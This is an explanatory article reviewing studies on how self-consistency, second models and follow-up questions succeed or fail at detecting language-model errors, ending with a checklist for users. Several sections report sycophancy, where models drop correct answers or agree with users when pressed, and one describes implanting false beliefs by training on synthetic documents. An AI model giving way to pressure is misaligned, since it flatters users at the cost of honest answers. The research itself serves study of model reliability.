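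Training on human feedback may add to the problem. Ding suggests that it can concentrate a model's replies on one answer without making that answer more likely to be right. GPT-4.1 gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.1 mini but was no more accurate. When at least 80% of its samples gave the same answer to a graduate-level science question, that answer was wrong 48% of the time. Some of the questions seem to be ambiguous or mislabelled, so a few of these answers may have been wrongly marked as errors.

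### Errors that survive 15 repeats

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated stable errors from the rest in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took a model's answer at temperature zero, then drew 15 more at a moderate temperature. They called a wrong first answer a self-consistent error if all 15 others meant the same thing, and an inconsistent error if any differed in meaning.

Across nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, the larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than the smaller ones. They made about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more, so those errors made up a larger share of their mistakes.

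To see which errors the usual detection methods miss, the researchers built two kinds of test set for each of four models. The wrong answers in one were all self-consistent errors, and those in the other were all inconsistent errors. The sets had equal numbers of wrong answers and equal numbers of correct ones. These are the average AUROCs over the four models and two datasets, one of trivia and one of school science:

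| Method | What it measures | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | How much ten sampled answers differ in meaning | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Word probabilities | How likely the model found its own words | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Self-assessment | The probability of "true" when the model judges its answer | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Probe | A classifier trained on the model's hidden states | 0.91 | 0.81 |
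| Probe, trained on the other dataset | The same | 0.89 | 0.75 |

Semantic entropy is a form of resampling, and its fall to the level of guessing follows from how the researchers sorted the errors. Self-consistent errors hardly vary by definition, so they get the lowest possible entropy. Correct answers sometimes do vary. If none of the wrong answers vary and a share $v$ of the correct ones do, then

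$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 - v}{2}$$

because a correct answer that doesn't vary ties with every wrong one, and a correct answer that varies ranks below them all. If 10% of correct answers vary, the AUROC is 0.45. The individual scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Scores above 0.5 were possible because a wrong answer that was the same in all 15 samples could still vary in the ten that semantic entropy used.

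In practice, a user sees both kinds of error. Based on the average scores above, semantic entropy would have an AUROC of about 0.67 if half of a model's errors were self-consistent, and about 0.80 if a fifth were. The drop for the other methods is more surprising, because they don't measure whether repeated answers match. Even a probe with access to the model's hidden states was worse at distinguishing correct answers from self-consistent errors than from other errors.

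*How Reliable are LLMs as Knowledge Bases?* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2024), an earlier study of 26 models, also found that larger models were more consistent when wrong. Each model had to pick out its own earlier answer from several sets of alternatives. Models that did this reliably for correct answers tended to do it for wrong ones too, with a correlation of 0.81 when the prompt contained no examples. Choosing a more consistent model may therefore raise both agreement rates in the Bayes calculation without widening the gap between them.

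### Consistency and correctness

Other researchers have varied the prompt rather than repeating it. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) tested 16 open models, none newer than Llama 3 from 2024, on multiple-choice questions. Depending on the benchmark, they shuffled the answer options, shuffled the worked examples in the prompt or paraphrased the question. They counted an answer as stable if two randomly chosen versions of the prompt had at least an 80% chance of producing the same answer.

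Average accuracy did not show how much the answers changed. Llama 2 13B Chat scored about 35% on a medical benchmark called Med-HALT under every version of the prompt, but its choice changed on 61% of the questions. The researchers call this prompt multiplicity. Errors on Med-HALT were often random. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, most errors were stable, which fits the idea that models learn popular myths from their training text.

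Ganesh and colleagues then made a stronger claim, that methods for detecting false answers "detect consistency, not correctness". They tested four methods, one of them based on resampling. For each model, they compared a method's average score for correct and incorrect answers, and then for stable and unstable ones. The table counts the methods that showed a statistically significant difference across the 16 models, at the 5% level:

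| Benchmark | Correct vs incorrect answers | Stable vs unstable answers |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Wiki-FACTOR (facts from Wikipedia) | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Med-HALT | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The claim holds for TruthfulQA, but on the other two benchmarks most of the methods also responded to correctness, so "not correctness" is too strong. The test also provides little evidence of how well a method would work on a single answer, because the researchers averaged all of a model's scores before comparing them, as they acknowledge. The most important finding for users, from TruthfulQA, is that agreement is least informative on questions with a popular wrong answer.

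### Gene selection, agents and clinical answers

Newer models can also repeat a wrong answer exactly. Riasat (2026), in *When Stability Fails*, gave three models a table of statistics about genes and asked them to select the ones whose activity differed between two conditions. DESeq2, a standard statistics program, supplied the reference answer. Riasat ran each prompt ten times and measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of genes in both lists divided by the number in either. The table shows the overlap with the reference:

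| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select genes under a strict threshold | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Select genes under a relaxed threshold | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Pick the top 20 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On the last task, every model gave the same list in all ten runs. If GPT-5.2 returned 20 genes as instructed, an overlap of 0.14 means only five of them were in the reference list. Claude's zeros are harder to interpret, because an empty list would also score zero and be the same in every run. In another task, though, Claude listed 20 gene names per run that weren't in the table.

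This study tested repetition and one change of wording. The new wording changed Gemini's list almost completely (an overlap of 0.08), but it also shifted the emphasis between statistical significance and effect size, so a different list wasn't necessarily a mistake. Riasat didn't ask linked questions, such as what significance value the table gives for a particular gene. A user could look up that value and compare it with the threshold.

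In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) tested only repetition, running an agent based on Llama 3.1 70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required searching for information. Of the 94 questions in their main analysis, the agent was right at least 80% of the time on 62. On another 21, it was right at most 20% of the time but gave the same answer in at least 60% of runs. The agent therefore settled on a wrong answer for about a quarter of the 83 questions in these two groups.

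The agent's hidden states were about equally similar across runs for correct answers and stable wrong ones, so they didn't distinguish the two groups. The number of steps the agent took varied about twice as much when it was wrong. That could be a useful warning sign when the final answers agree, but the researchers defined the groups after seeing the data, so it needs to be tested on new questions.

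The reasons a model gives for a medical answer may not have influenced that answer. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 medical exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They then removed each concept from the question in turn and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. It changed less often for correct answers (21%) than for wrong ones (40%), and less often when the model's repeated answers agreed more (rank correlation −0.47). Bolla and colleagues conclude that neither accuracy nor consistency shows whether the stated reasons influenced the answer.

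The correlation arises partly because the measure counts any change of answer as an effect of the missing concept. The model OpenBioLLM gave its most common answer in 73% of repeated runs, so two runs would differ at least 27% of the time even with nothing removed. Its answers changed for 28% of the concepts. If Bolla and colleagues used the same settings in both tests, chance could explain nearly all of those changes. Chance explains much less for MedGemma, which gave its most common answer 96% of the time but changed its answer for 23% of the concepts. A correct diagnosis may also stay the same when one symptom is removed because several others support it.

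This study covered repetition and paraphrase. It also removed a concept, which is similar to asking a linked question about changed conditions. However, it measured whether the stated reasons affected the answer, not how many wrong answers a follow-up would catch.

### When the follow-ups share the mistake

The best evidence about linked questions comes from researchers who deliberately created false beliefs in a model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) did this separately for 24 false claims, such as that cakes normally bake at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 supporting documents and trained Llama 3.3 70B on them along with ordinary web pages.

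They then asked about consequences of each claim without mentioning the claim itself. For the cake claim, they asked about heat safety in commercial bakeries and for an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. The replies often fitted the false claim, so comparing them with the model's answer about baking temperatures would have revealed no contradiction. For most types of claim, the model also kept to its answer when told that its training had included something false, and throughout a four-turn debate in which Claude Sonnet 4 pointed out contradictions.

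These results show that one false belief can shape a model's replies to linked questions, but not how often this happens with ordinary mistakes. The researchers based the documents on a detailed account of a world in which the claim was true, which gave it more thorough support than most real misconceptions have. The account included the claim's implications, so the model may have learned some of them directly.

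Shallower mistakes should be easier to catch. When Slocum and colleagues edited the model's parameters directly instead of training it on documents, the edits often changed one consequence of a claim but not the others. Claims that conflict with much other knowledge were also fragile. A model trained to treat gravity as an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

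Mancoridis and Hitzig also tested more than repetition, by having a model produce something with a given property, such as a valid example of a concept, and then judge whether it has that property. Across ten models, those that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of the medical mistakes in a set that clinicians had confirmed, even after the researchers controlled for scores on a medical exam. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. The finding is a reason not to choose a model for its consistency, but it doesn't help a user decide whether to trust a particular answer. The researchers note that they haven't fully separated consistency from a tendency to say yes.

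None of these studies counted how often a model's answers to linked questions contradicted its naturally occurring stable errors. Xu and colleagues tested only target answers that were already correct. Jin and colleagues, who worked with medical images, asked a linked question only when a model's two answers differed, so the question could not have caught an error that the model repeated.

### Reaching knowledge that the mistake hasn't affected

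A follow-up is most likely to expose a stable error if the model learned the follow-up's answer from different material than it learned the error from. A model with the false belief about cakes would probably write the wrong temperature into a new cake recipe. It might still give the correct 180°C for a Victoria sponge, because British cookbooks state that figure and the false documents may not mention Victoria sponges.

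Users rarely know where a model learned something, and two questions that seem unrelated may depend on the same underlying error. Asking about a specific case, a different unit or a direct calculation is a reasonable way to test an answer against other things the model has learned, but no study has measured how often this exposes errors the model makes consistently.

### Asking a second model

A different model may not make the same mistake. When Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read the first model's answer, trained a probe on the second model's hidden states, and combined that probe's score with the original probe's. On self-consistent errors, the average AUROC rose from 0.81 to 0.86, or from 0.75 to 0.83 when the training data came from the other dataset.

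Much of this gain may come from using a stronger second model. For answers by Qwen2.5-7B to science questions, a probe on the model's own hidden states scored 0.825. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.874 alone and 0.879 when combined with the first probe. With Qwen2.5-72B as the second model, the best combination gave no weight to the original model. Smaller models helped less, although a 3-billion-parameter Llama model raised the score to 0.845.

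Cross-model probes need labelled answers and access to hidden states. A user without these can ask the second model the same question and compare the answers. Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, designed a cheaper version with two stages:

1. **Sample ten answers from the first model.** If they mostly agree, accept the answer. If they differ widely, reject it.
2. **Consult a second model about the cases in between.** Sample ten answers from it and accept the original answer if the two sets agree well enough.

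With Llama 3 70B as the second model, this raised the AUROC by up to 0.10 on two datasets and 0.07 on a third, compared with resampling alone. To get 95% of the gain, the researchers had to consult the second model on 72% to 87% of the questions, so being selective only modestly reduced its use.

Stable errors get through at the first stage, because the method accepts ten matching answers without consulting the second model, even if all ten are wrong. Someone who is mainly worried about stable errors should instead use the second model on answers that look settled, since resampling already shows that the others are doubtful. Better analysis of the repeats is unlikely to solve the problem. Xue and colleagues trained a neural network to extract as much as it could from the pattern of agreement among repeated answers, and it did little better than existing methods.

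A second model can't catch a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, and some studies suggest that this is common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, especially if they had the same developer or were both accurate overall. When a Llama model for images and text and a related text model were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time.

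Using another developer's model doesn't remove the problem. Ding compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 15 cases (67%), compared with 31% expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched GPT-4.1's wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%). Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 6 of 12 (50%), which was not statistically significant.

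Adding more models may not help either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote discarded a correct answer on about 14% of them.

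*LLMs as a Jury* reports a more encouraging result for unanimous answers. All four models agreed on a wrong answer in 6 of 198 graduate-level science questions and none of 530 mathematics problems. Two of the six were correct but in a format that the grader didn't recognise, and another was the heat figure in the wrong unit. The six are counted out of all 198 science questions, so the error rate among unanimous answers would be higher unless the models agreed on every question.

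These figures are hard to compare with the 9.6% overlap that Tan and colleagues found, because their questions had open answers and an overlap counted only if the second model also gave the wrong answer every time. Multiple-choice questions have few wrong options, and one is often more tempting than the rest. Agreement between two models is therefore stronger evidence on an open question than on a multiple-choice one.

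### Using outside evidence

A search can correct a mistake that every model shares. Ganesh and colleagues gave models passages from Wikipedia on two benchmarks built from Wikipedia. With the passages, more answers were stable and correct. Many stable errors turned into answers that varied with the wording, while a smaller number of unstable answers became stable errors. An agreement check catches varying errors more easily, so a search could make the check more useful even when it doesn't correct the answer.

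The answers varied because different wordings often retrieved different documents. The opposite problem arises when every search finds the same misleading page, because agreement between the answers then adds no evidence beyond that page. In Mehta and Datta's study, the number of steps the agent took varied less across its ten runs when the documents it read were more similar (a correlation of −0.63). A user can guard against this problem by checking which sources the answers came from and looking for one that doesn't copy the others.

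For some questions, a calculation is a better check than asking a model more questions. In the gene task, a spreadsheet filter could apply the threshold and show whether each listed gene was in the table.

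## Correct answers that fail the check

A check can also reject a correct answer. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, one follow-up flagged 250, of which 70 were correct. Such false alarms can happen because the model gets the follow-up wrong, because it changes a correct answer when the user sounds doubtful, or because someone misjudges whether two correct replies are consistent. These causes leave different signs, so a user can often recognise a false alarm before discarding the answer.

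### Facts that a model knows in one direction

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but when asked about Mary Lee Pfeiffer, it could not name her son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities. It identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. When they asked for the child of each parent, GPT-4 named the celebrity in only 33% of cases, even though they asked each question ten times and needed only one correct answer. A user who checked the parents' names by reversing the question would have rejected about two thirds of these correct answers.

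The likely reason is that most text about Tom Cruise's family mentions him first. A model learns by predicting the next words, so its training often goes from Cruise to Pfeiffer and rarely the other way. To test this, the researchers trained GPT-3 on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne. When the training text gave the description first, the model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. Models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt, so the problem was retrieving the fact rather than doing the logic.

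The effect is smaller in newer models but still exists. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, a direct question asks where the band Oasis played their first gig, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The comparison covered only facts that a model had evidently stored, meaning that it could supply them when shown the preceding Wikipedia text. With reasoning off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of these facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. With reasoning on, both figures rose above 90% and the gap shrank to two points.

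The paper doesn't report how many facts GPT-5 recalled in only one direction, but its totals give a possible range. Without reasoning, checking with a reversed question would have wrongly rejected between 11% and 31% of GPT-5's correct direct answers. With reasoning, it would have wrongly rejected roughly 2% to 7%, which is low enough for the check to be useful.

Models' disadvantage on reverse questions disappeared with multiple choice. Given four options, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models have learned the link in both directions but fail to recall it in one. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) are more sceptical. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, they studied training methods that reduce the reversal curse and found signs that the resulting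 models store the two directions as separate entries. Either way, failing the reverse question is weak evidence that the direct answer is wrong.

A model may also fail a follow-up to an answer it recalls reliably, because follow-up questions often move from a famous thing to a less famous one, such as from a film star to his mother. Gemini 3 Pro had stored nearly all the facts from both popular and little-read Wikipedia pages, but without reasoning it recalled 84.6% of those from the most popular fifth of pages and only 63.3% from the least popular fifth.

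In this kind of false alarm, the model usually replies "I don't know" or gives a different guess each time. The user can switch reasoning on or offer a choice of names. If the model then picks Tom Cruise from four actors, the mismatch probably came from a failure of recall, although a random guess would be right a quarter of the time.

### Wording that pushes the reply one way

Suppose a model correctly says that Christmas 2026 falls on a Friday, and the user then asks, "New Year's Day 2027 is a Friday too, right?" The word "right" can change the model's reply even though it adds no information about the calendar.

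In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) changed yes-or-no questions by replacing words with synonyms or antonyms, adding phrases that seek agreement, and making those phrases stronger. Many models said "Yes" more often when the question sought agreement. The models had particular trouble with antonyms. Some of these tendencies were present before the training that turns a model into an assistant, and that training didn't fully remove them.

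A follow-up question that uses an antonym can also mislead the user. "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" and "Is the Danube shorter than the Rhine?" need opposite answers, so a user who expects the same answer to both will wrongly see a contradiction. Some pairs of antonyms also leave a middle ground, so a model can deny both that a film was good and that it was bad without contradicting itself.

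In *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, Parikh (2026) found that older models tended to agree slightly more when the user added "right?" to a question, but many newer ones agreed much less. The study tested 106 models on 20 personal decisions, such as whether to call a cat Luna or Willow. On average, models said yes to 48% of neutral questions like "Is Luna the better choice?", 41% of those ending in "right?" and 68% of those ending in "maybe?". Adding "right?" changed the share of yes answers by +4 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo but −28 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and by +7 for Claude 3 Haiku but −39 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

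Newer models are still swayed by what the user wants to hear. When the user wrote "I've settled on Luna. Is it the better choice?", agreement rose by 24 points on average, and in 105 of the 106 models. The effect of "right?" depended on the neutral question Parikh compared it with. It averaged −7 points against "Is Luna the better choice?" and −17 against "Should I go with Luna?". These were matters of taste with no correct answer, so the effect on a question about weekdays may be much smaller. Even so, a user can't just assume that models lean towards yes and adjust for it.

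Rewording a question as yes-or-no can change a model's answer. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models legal texts and asked the same questions in several forms. When GPT-4o chose between two options in English, such as "valid" and "void", it picked the second 37% of the time. When the question named only the first option ("Is this clause valid?"), it said no 63% of the time. A user comparing the two forms would find many contradictions, whichever answers were correct.

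The models in Braun's study seem to have rejected whichever option the question named, whether that took a "yes" or a "no". When the question was "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", answering "no" meant choosing "valid", and all five models chose "valid" less often than in the neutral version. This pattern appeared only in English, not in German or Polish. Braun concludes that models lean towards the word "no" whatever it means, but the published counts suggest otherwise.

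A user should repeat the question exactly before blaming its wording for conflicting answers. *BiAxisBias* (2026) asked models whether they agreed with various statements. Two replies conflicted 7.0% of the time when the wordings were different but equivalent, and 4.2% of the time when the wording was the same. More than half of the apparent wording effect was therefore ordinary variation between replies.

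Some rewordings also change the question. Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, found that the most consistent of five older models gave its majority answer to about 91% of paraphrases. One question was whether higher education should be free for students, and a paraphrase of it was whether it would be fair to make university "accessible without financial burden". Someone who favours loans or grants could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second.

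If the wording caused the conflict, it should disappear when the user asks an open question ("Which day of the week is 1 January 2027?") or names both options without favouring either.

### Confirming an answer and producing one

Confirming an answer is a different task for a language model from producing one. In September 2023, ChatGPT correctly answered 15 when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2024) used this example to introduce a test of whether a model's answers are consistent across the two tasks.

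A model that approved everything would look perfectly consistent, so the researchers sometimes asked for a deliberately wrong answer, which the model then had to reject. In other tasks, the model had to pick the better of two texts shown in random order. GPT-4 was consistent 76% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Its rate was 95% for trivia questions and 76% for arithmetic. These figures don't directly measure the rate of false alarms, because a model could also fail by giving a correct answer when asked for a wrong one.

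Current models are usually better at confirming a fact than producing it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight small open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a fictional disease. The models learned to recognise a correct answer before they could give it. When training moved on to other subjects, they lost the ability to give the answer before they lost the ability to recognise it. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar pattern with real share prices and basketball scores.

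Correct answers therefore usually pass a confirmation check, but they can still fail when a fact has changed. The researchers replaced some of the invented answers with new ones and continued training. The models then gave the new answer to open questions, but accepted both the new and old answers when asked to confirm them. In the same way, a model might correctly name a company's current chief executive, then contradict that answer by wrongly saying yes when asked whether her predecessor holds the job.

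The training text never said that the old answer was out of date, and such corrections are often missing in real life too. If one reply would have been right a few years ago, the user can ask about both people and include a date in the question. If the model places the predecessor's term earlier, the conflict is resolved.

### Doubting the model's answer

Many users check an answer by asking "Are you sure?", which mainly tests whether the model keeps its answer when the user doubts it. This isn't a linked question, because the reply doesn't depend on any other fact.

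Xie, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Ask Again, Then Fail*, asked ChatGPT a follow-up question after it had answered correctly. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, accuracy fell from 67% to 22%. ChatGPT kept only a third of its correct answers, fewer than the half it would have kept by answering at random. It seems to have treated the follow-up question as a hint that it was wrong. On a task that required tracking whether a coin was heads up, accuracy fell by 32 percentage points.

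Repeating the challenge can lower accuracy further. In *Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (2025), He, Ramachandran and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 Flash to "Think again" nine times in a row after each of nearly 3,000 mathematics questions. Its accuracy fell from 40.7% to a low of 30.1%. When they instead repeated the question nine times, on a smaller set, accuracy changed by no more than 2.8 points, so the challenge caused most of the loss.

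He and colleagues described the changes with two probabilities: $p_{TF}$, the chance that a correct answer becomes wrong at the next challenge, and $p_{FT}$, the chance that a wrong one becomes correct. If these stay the same from turn to turn, accuracy eventually settles at

$$\text{long-run accuracy} = \frac{p_{FT}}{p_{TF} + p_{FT}}$$

If a model abandons 10% of its correct answers and fixes 5% of its wrong ones at each turn, its accuracy approaches 33%, whatever it was at the start. This explains why challenges can appear to help on very hard questions, where accuracy starts low. GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and gained about two points under repeated challenges. Random switching between options would also raise a score that low.

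Results for more capable models vary greatly. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, asked four models 200 reasoning and mathematics questions, then replied to each answer with either "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!":

| Model | Correct at first | "Are you sure?": correct answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": correct answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers fixed |
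|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

GPT-5.2 lost 54% of its correct answers after a mild question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 71% after a flat contradiction. Gemini 3 Pro lost very few in either case. A follow-up that does almost no harm with one model can therefore be useless for checking another, and a model that keeps its correct answers after one kind of challenge may lose them after the other.

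Oddly, GPT-5.2 lost more correct answers after a question than after a contradiction. Saadat and Nemzer marked the second reply in each exchange as either correct or incorrect, so a reply that withdrew an answer without offering a new one may have counted as an error. They don't report how much reasoning each model used. The table omits wrong answers that changed to different wrong answers, so it can't be used to measure how well a challenge separates right answers from wrong ones.

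Asking for a confidence rating from 1 to 100 avoids challenging the answer, but the study doesn't show that this works better. Saadat and Nemzer added up the ratings for correct answers and subtracted those for wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score, 13,795. A model with the same accuracy that rated every answer 100 would have scored 13,800.

Later studies also found that models abandoned correct answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers, depending on the model, and a false counterclaim changed 15% to 34%. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges containing no new information turned correct answers into wrong ones, but that neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrected wrong answers. If that holds generally, a user who accepts the revised answer will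 usually be worse off.

Pushing a model harder reveals little more than the first push does. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026), a simulated user pressed eight models over three turns to accept a particular answer. When a model had accepted the answer by the end, it had first done so after the first push in 84% of cases. Plain repetition worked slightly better than emotional appeals or bad arguments.

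A model's confidence after it changes its answer doesn't indicate whether the new answer is correct. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that gave up a correct answer under pressure from other agents assigned the new, wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. The model's reasoning can be more helpful if the user can see it. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) found that when models with strong reasoning gave in to pressure, most often their reasoning still reached the correct option but their final answer switched to a wrong one. If an answer contradicts the reasoning above it, the model probably changed the answer to agree with the user.

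If a model changes its answer when challenged, the user can ask the original question again in a fresh session, without expressing doubt. If the first answer returns, the challenge probably caused the change. This doesn't prove the first answer correct, since models can also give the same wrong answer repeatedly.

### Mistakes in comparing the replies

Sometimes the model answers both questions correctly but still fails the check. Suppose it says that Kate Hudson's mother is Goldie Hawn, and the user reverses the question by asking for the name of Goldie Hawn's child. "Oliver Hudson" is a correct reply, because he is Hawn's son, but a program that expects "Kate Hudson" will report a mismatch.

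Reversing a sentence often causes a correct answer to fail the check. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" isn't always a valid inverse of "A is B". If Anya is a dentist in Leeds, "Who is a dentist in Leeds?" has many correct answers besides Anya. A model may also favour one valid answer when producing its own but accept several when judging them. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) accounts for this difference when measuring consistency.

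Questions with only one correct answer are hard to write. Calderon and colleagues began with 5,000 candidate facts and used a model with web search to reject questions that were unclear or had several answers. They dropped a fact if any of its questions was rejected, which left about 2,200. Follow-ups that a user writes quickly will probably include some with more than one right answer.

Correct replies can also differ in detail, like "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" in the earlier example. Calderon and colleagues used a model to mark answers, gave such replies a separate label, and left them out of the scores. Markers based on Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed 98.2% of the time. Marking errors are probably more common for linked questions, which are harder to judge.

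A judge's verdict can depend on how the user asks for it. *When Wording Steers the Evaluation* (2026) tested 14 models as judges, and the framing of the question affected all of them. Some, including Llama models, tended to agree with the statement they were judging, while OpenAI's GPT models tended to reject it. "Do these replies contradict each other?" and "Can these replies both be true?" could therefore produce incompatible verdicts about the same pair. Asking both questions is an easy way to test the judge. If the verdicts conflict, the user should read the replies and check whether both could be true in any situation.

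### What to do when an answer fails

A sensible order is to start with the causes that the user can rule out without asking the model anything:

1. **Reread the linked question.** Work out whether a correct target answer really requires the reply you expected. Look for several possible answers, a missing date, an antonym or a phrase such as "right?". If the question is faulty, ignore its result. In the earlier example, the chance that the answer is correct then goes back to 70%, where it was before the check, and not up to the 84% of an answer that passed.
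2. **Repeat it alone.** Put the same words to the model several times in fresh sessions, with reasoning on if possible. If the replies vary or the model says it doesn't know, it probably can't answer the linked question, and the mismatch is weak evidence about the target answer. If the same conflicting reply keeps coming back, the conflict is more likely to be real.
3. **Reword it neutrally.** Use an open question, or name both options. If the conflict disappears under several neutral wordings, the first wording probably caused it.
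4. **Consult a source.** Look up the target answer, or the linked one if it is easier to find. A calendar that shows 1 January 2027 as a Friday also settles the day of Christmas 2026.

The second and third steps are risky because a user who keeps asking until the replies agree will also accept some wrong answers. Suppose the user repeats the check once for each of the 250 flagged answers, and the replies again agree for 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. If the second result is independent of the first, 63 of the 70 correct answers pass, but so do 72 of the 180 wrong ones. An answer that fails once and then passes is therefore correct only 47% of the time, and it still needs to be looked up unless the user has found a specific fault in the first question.
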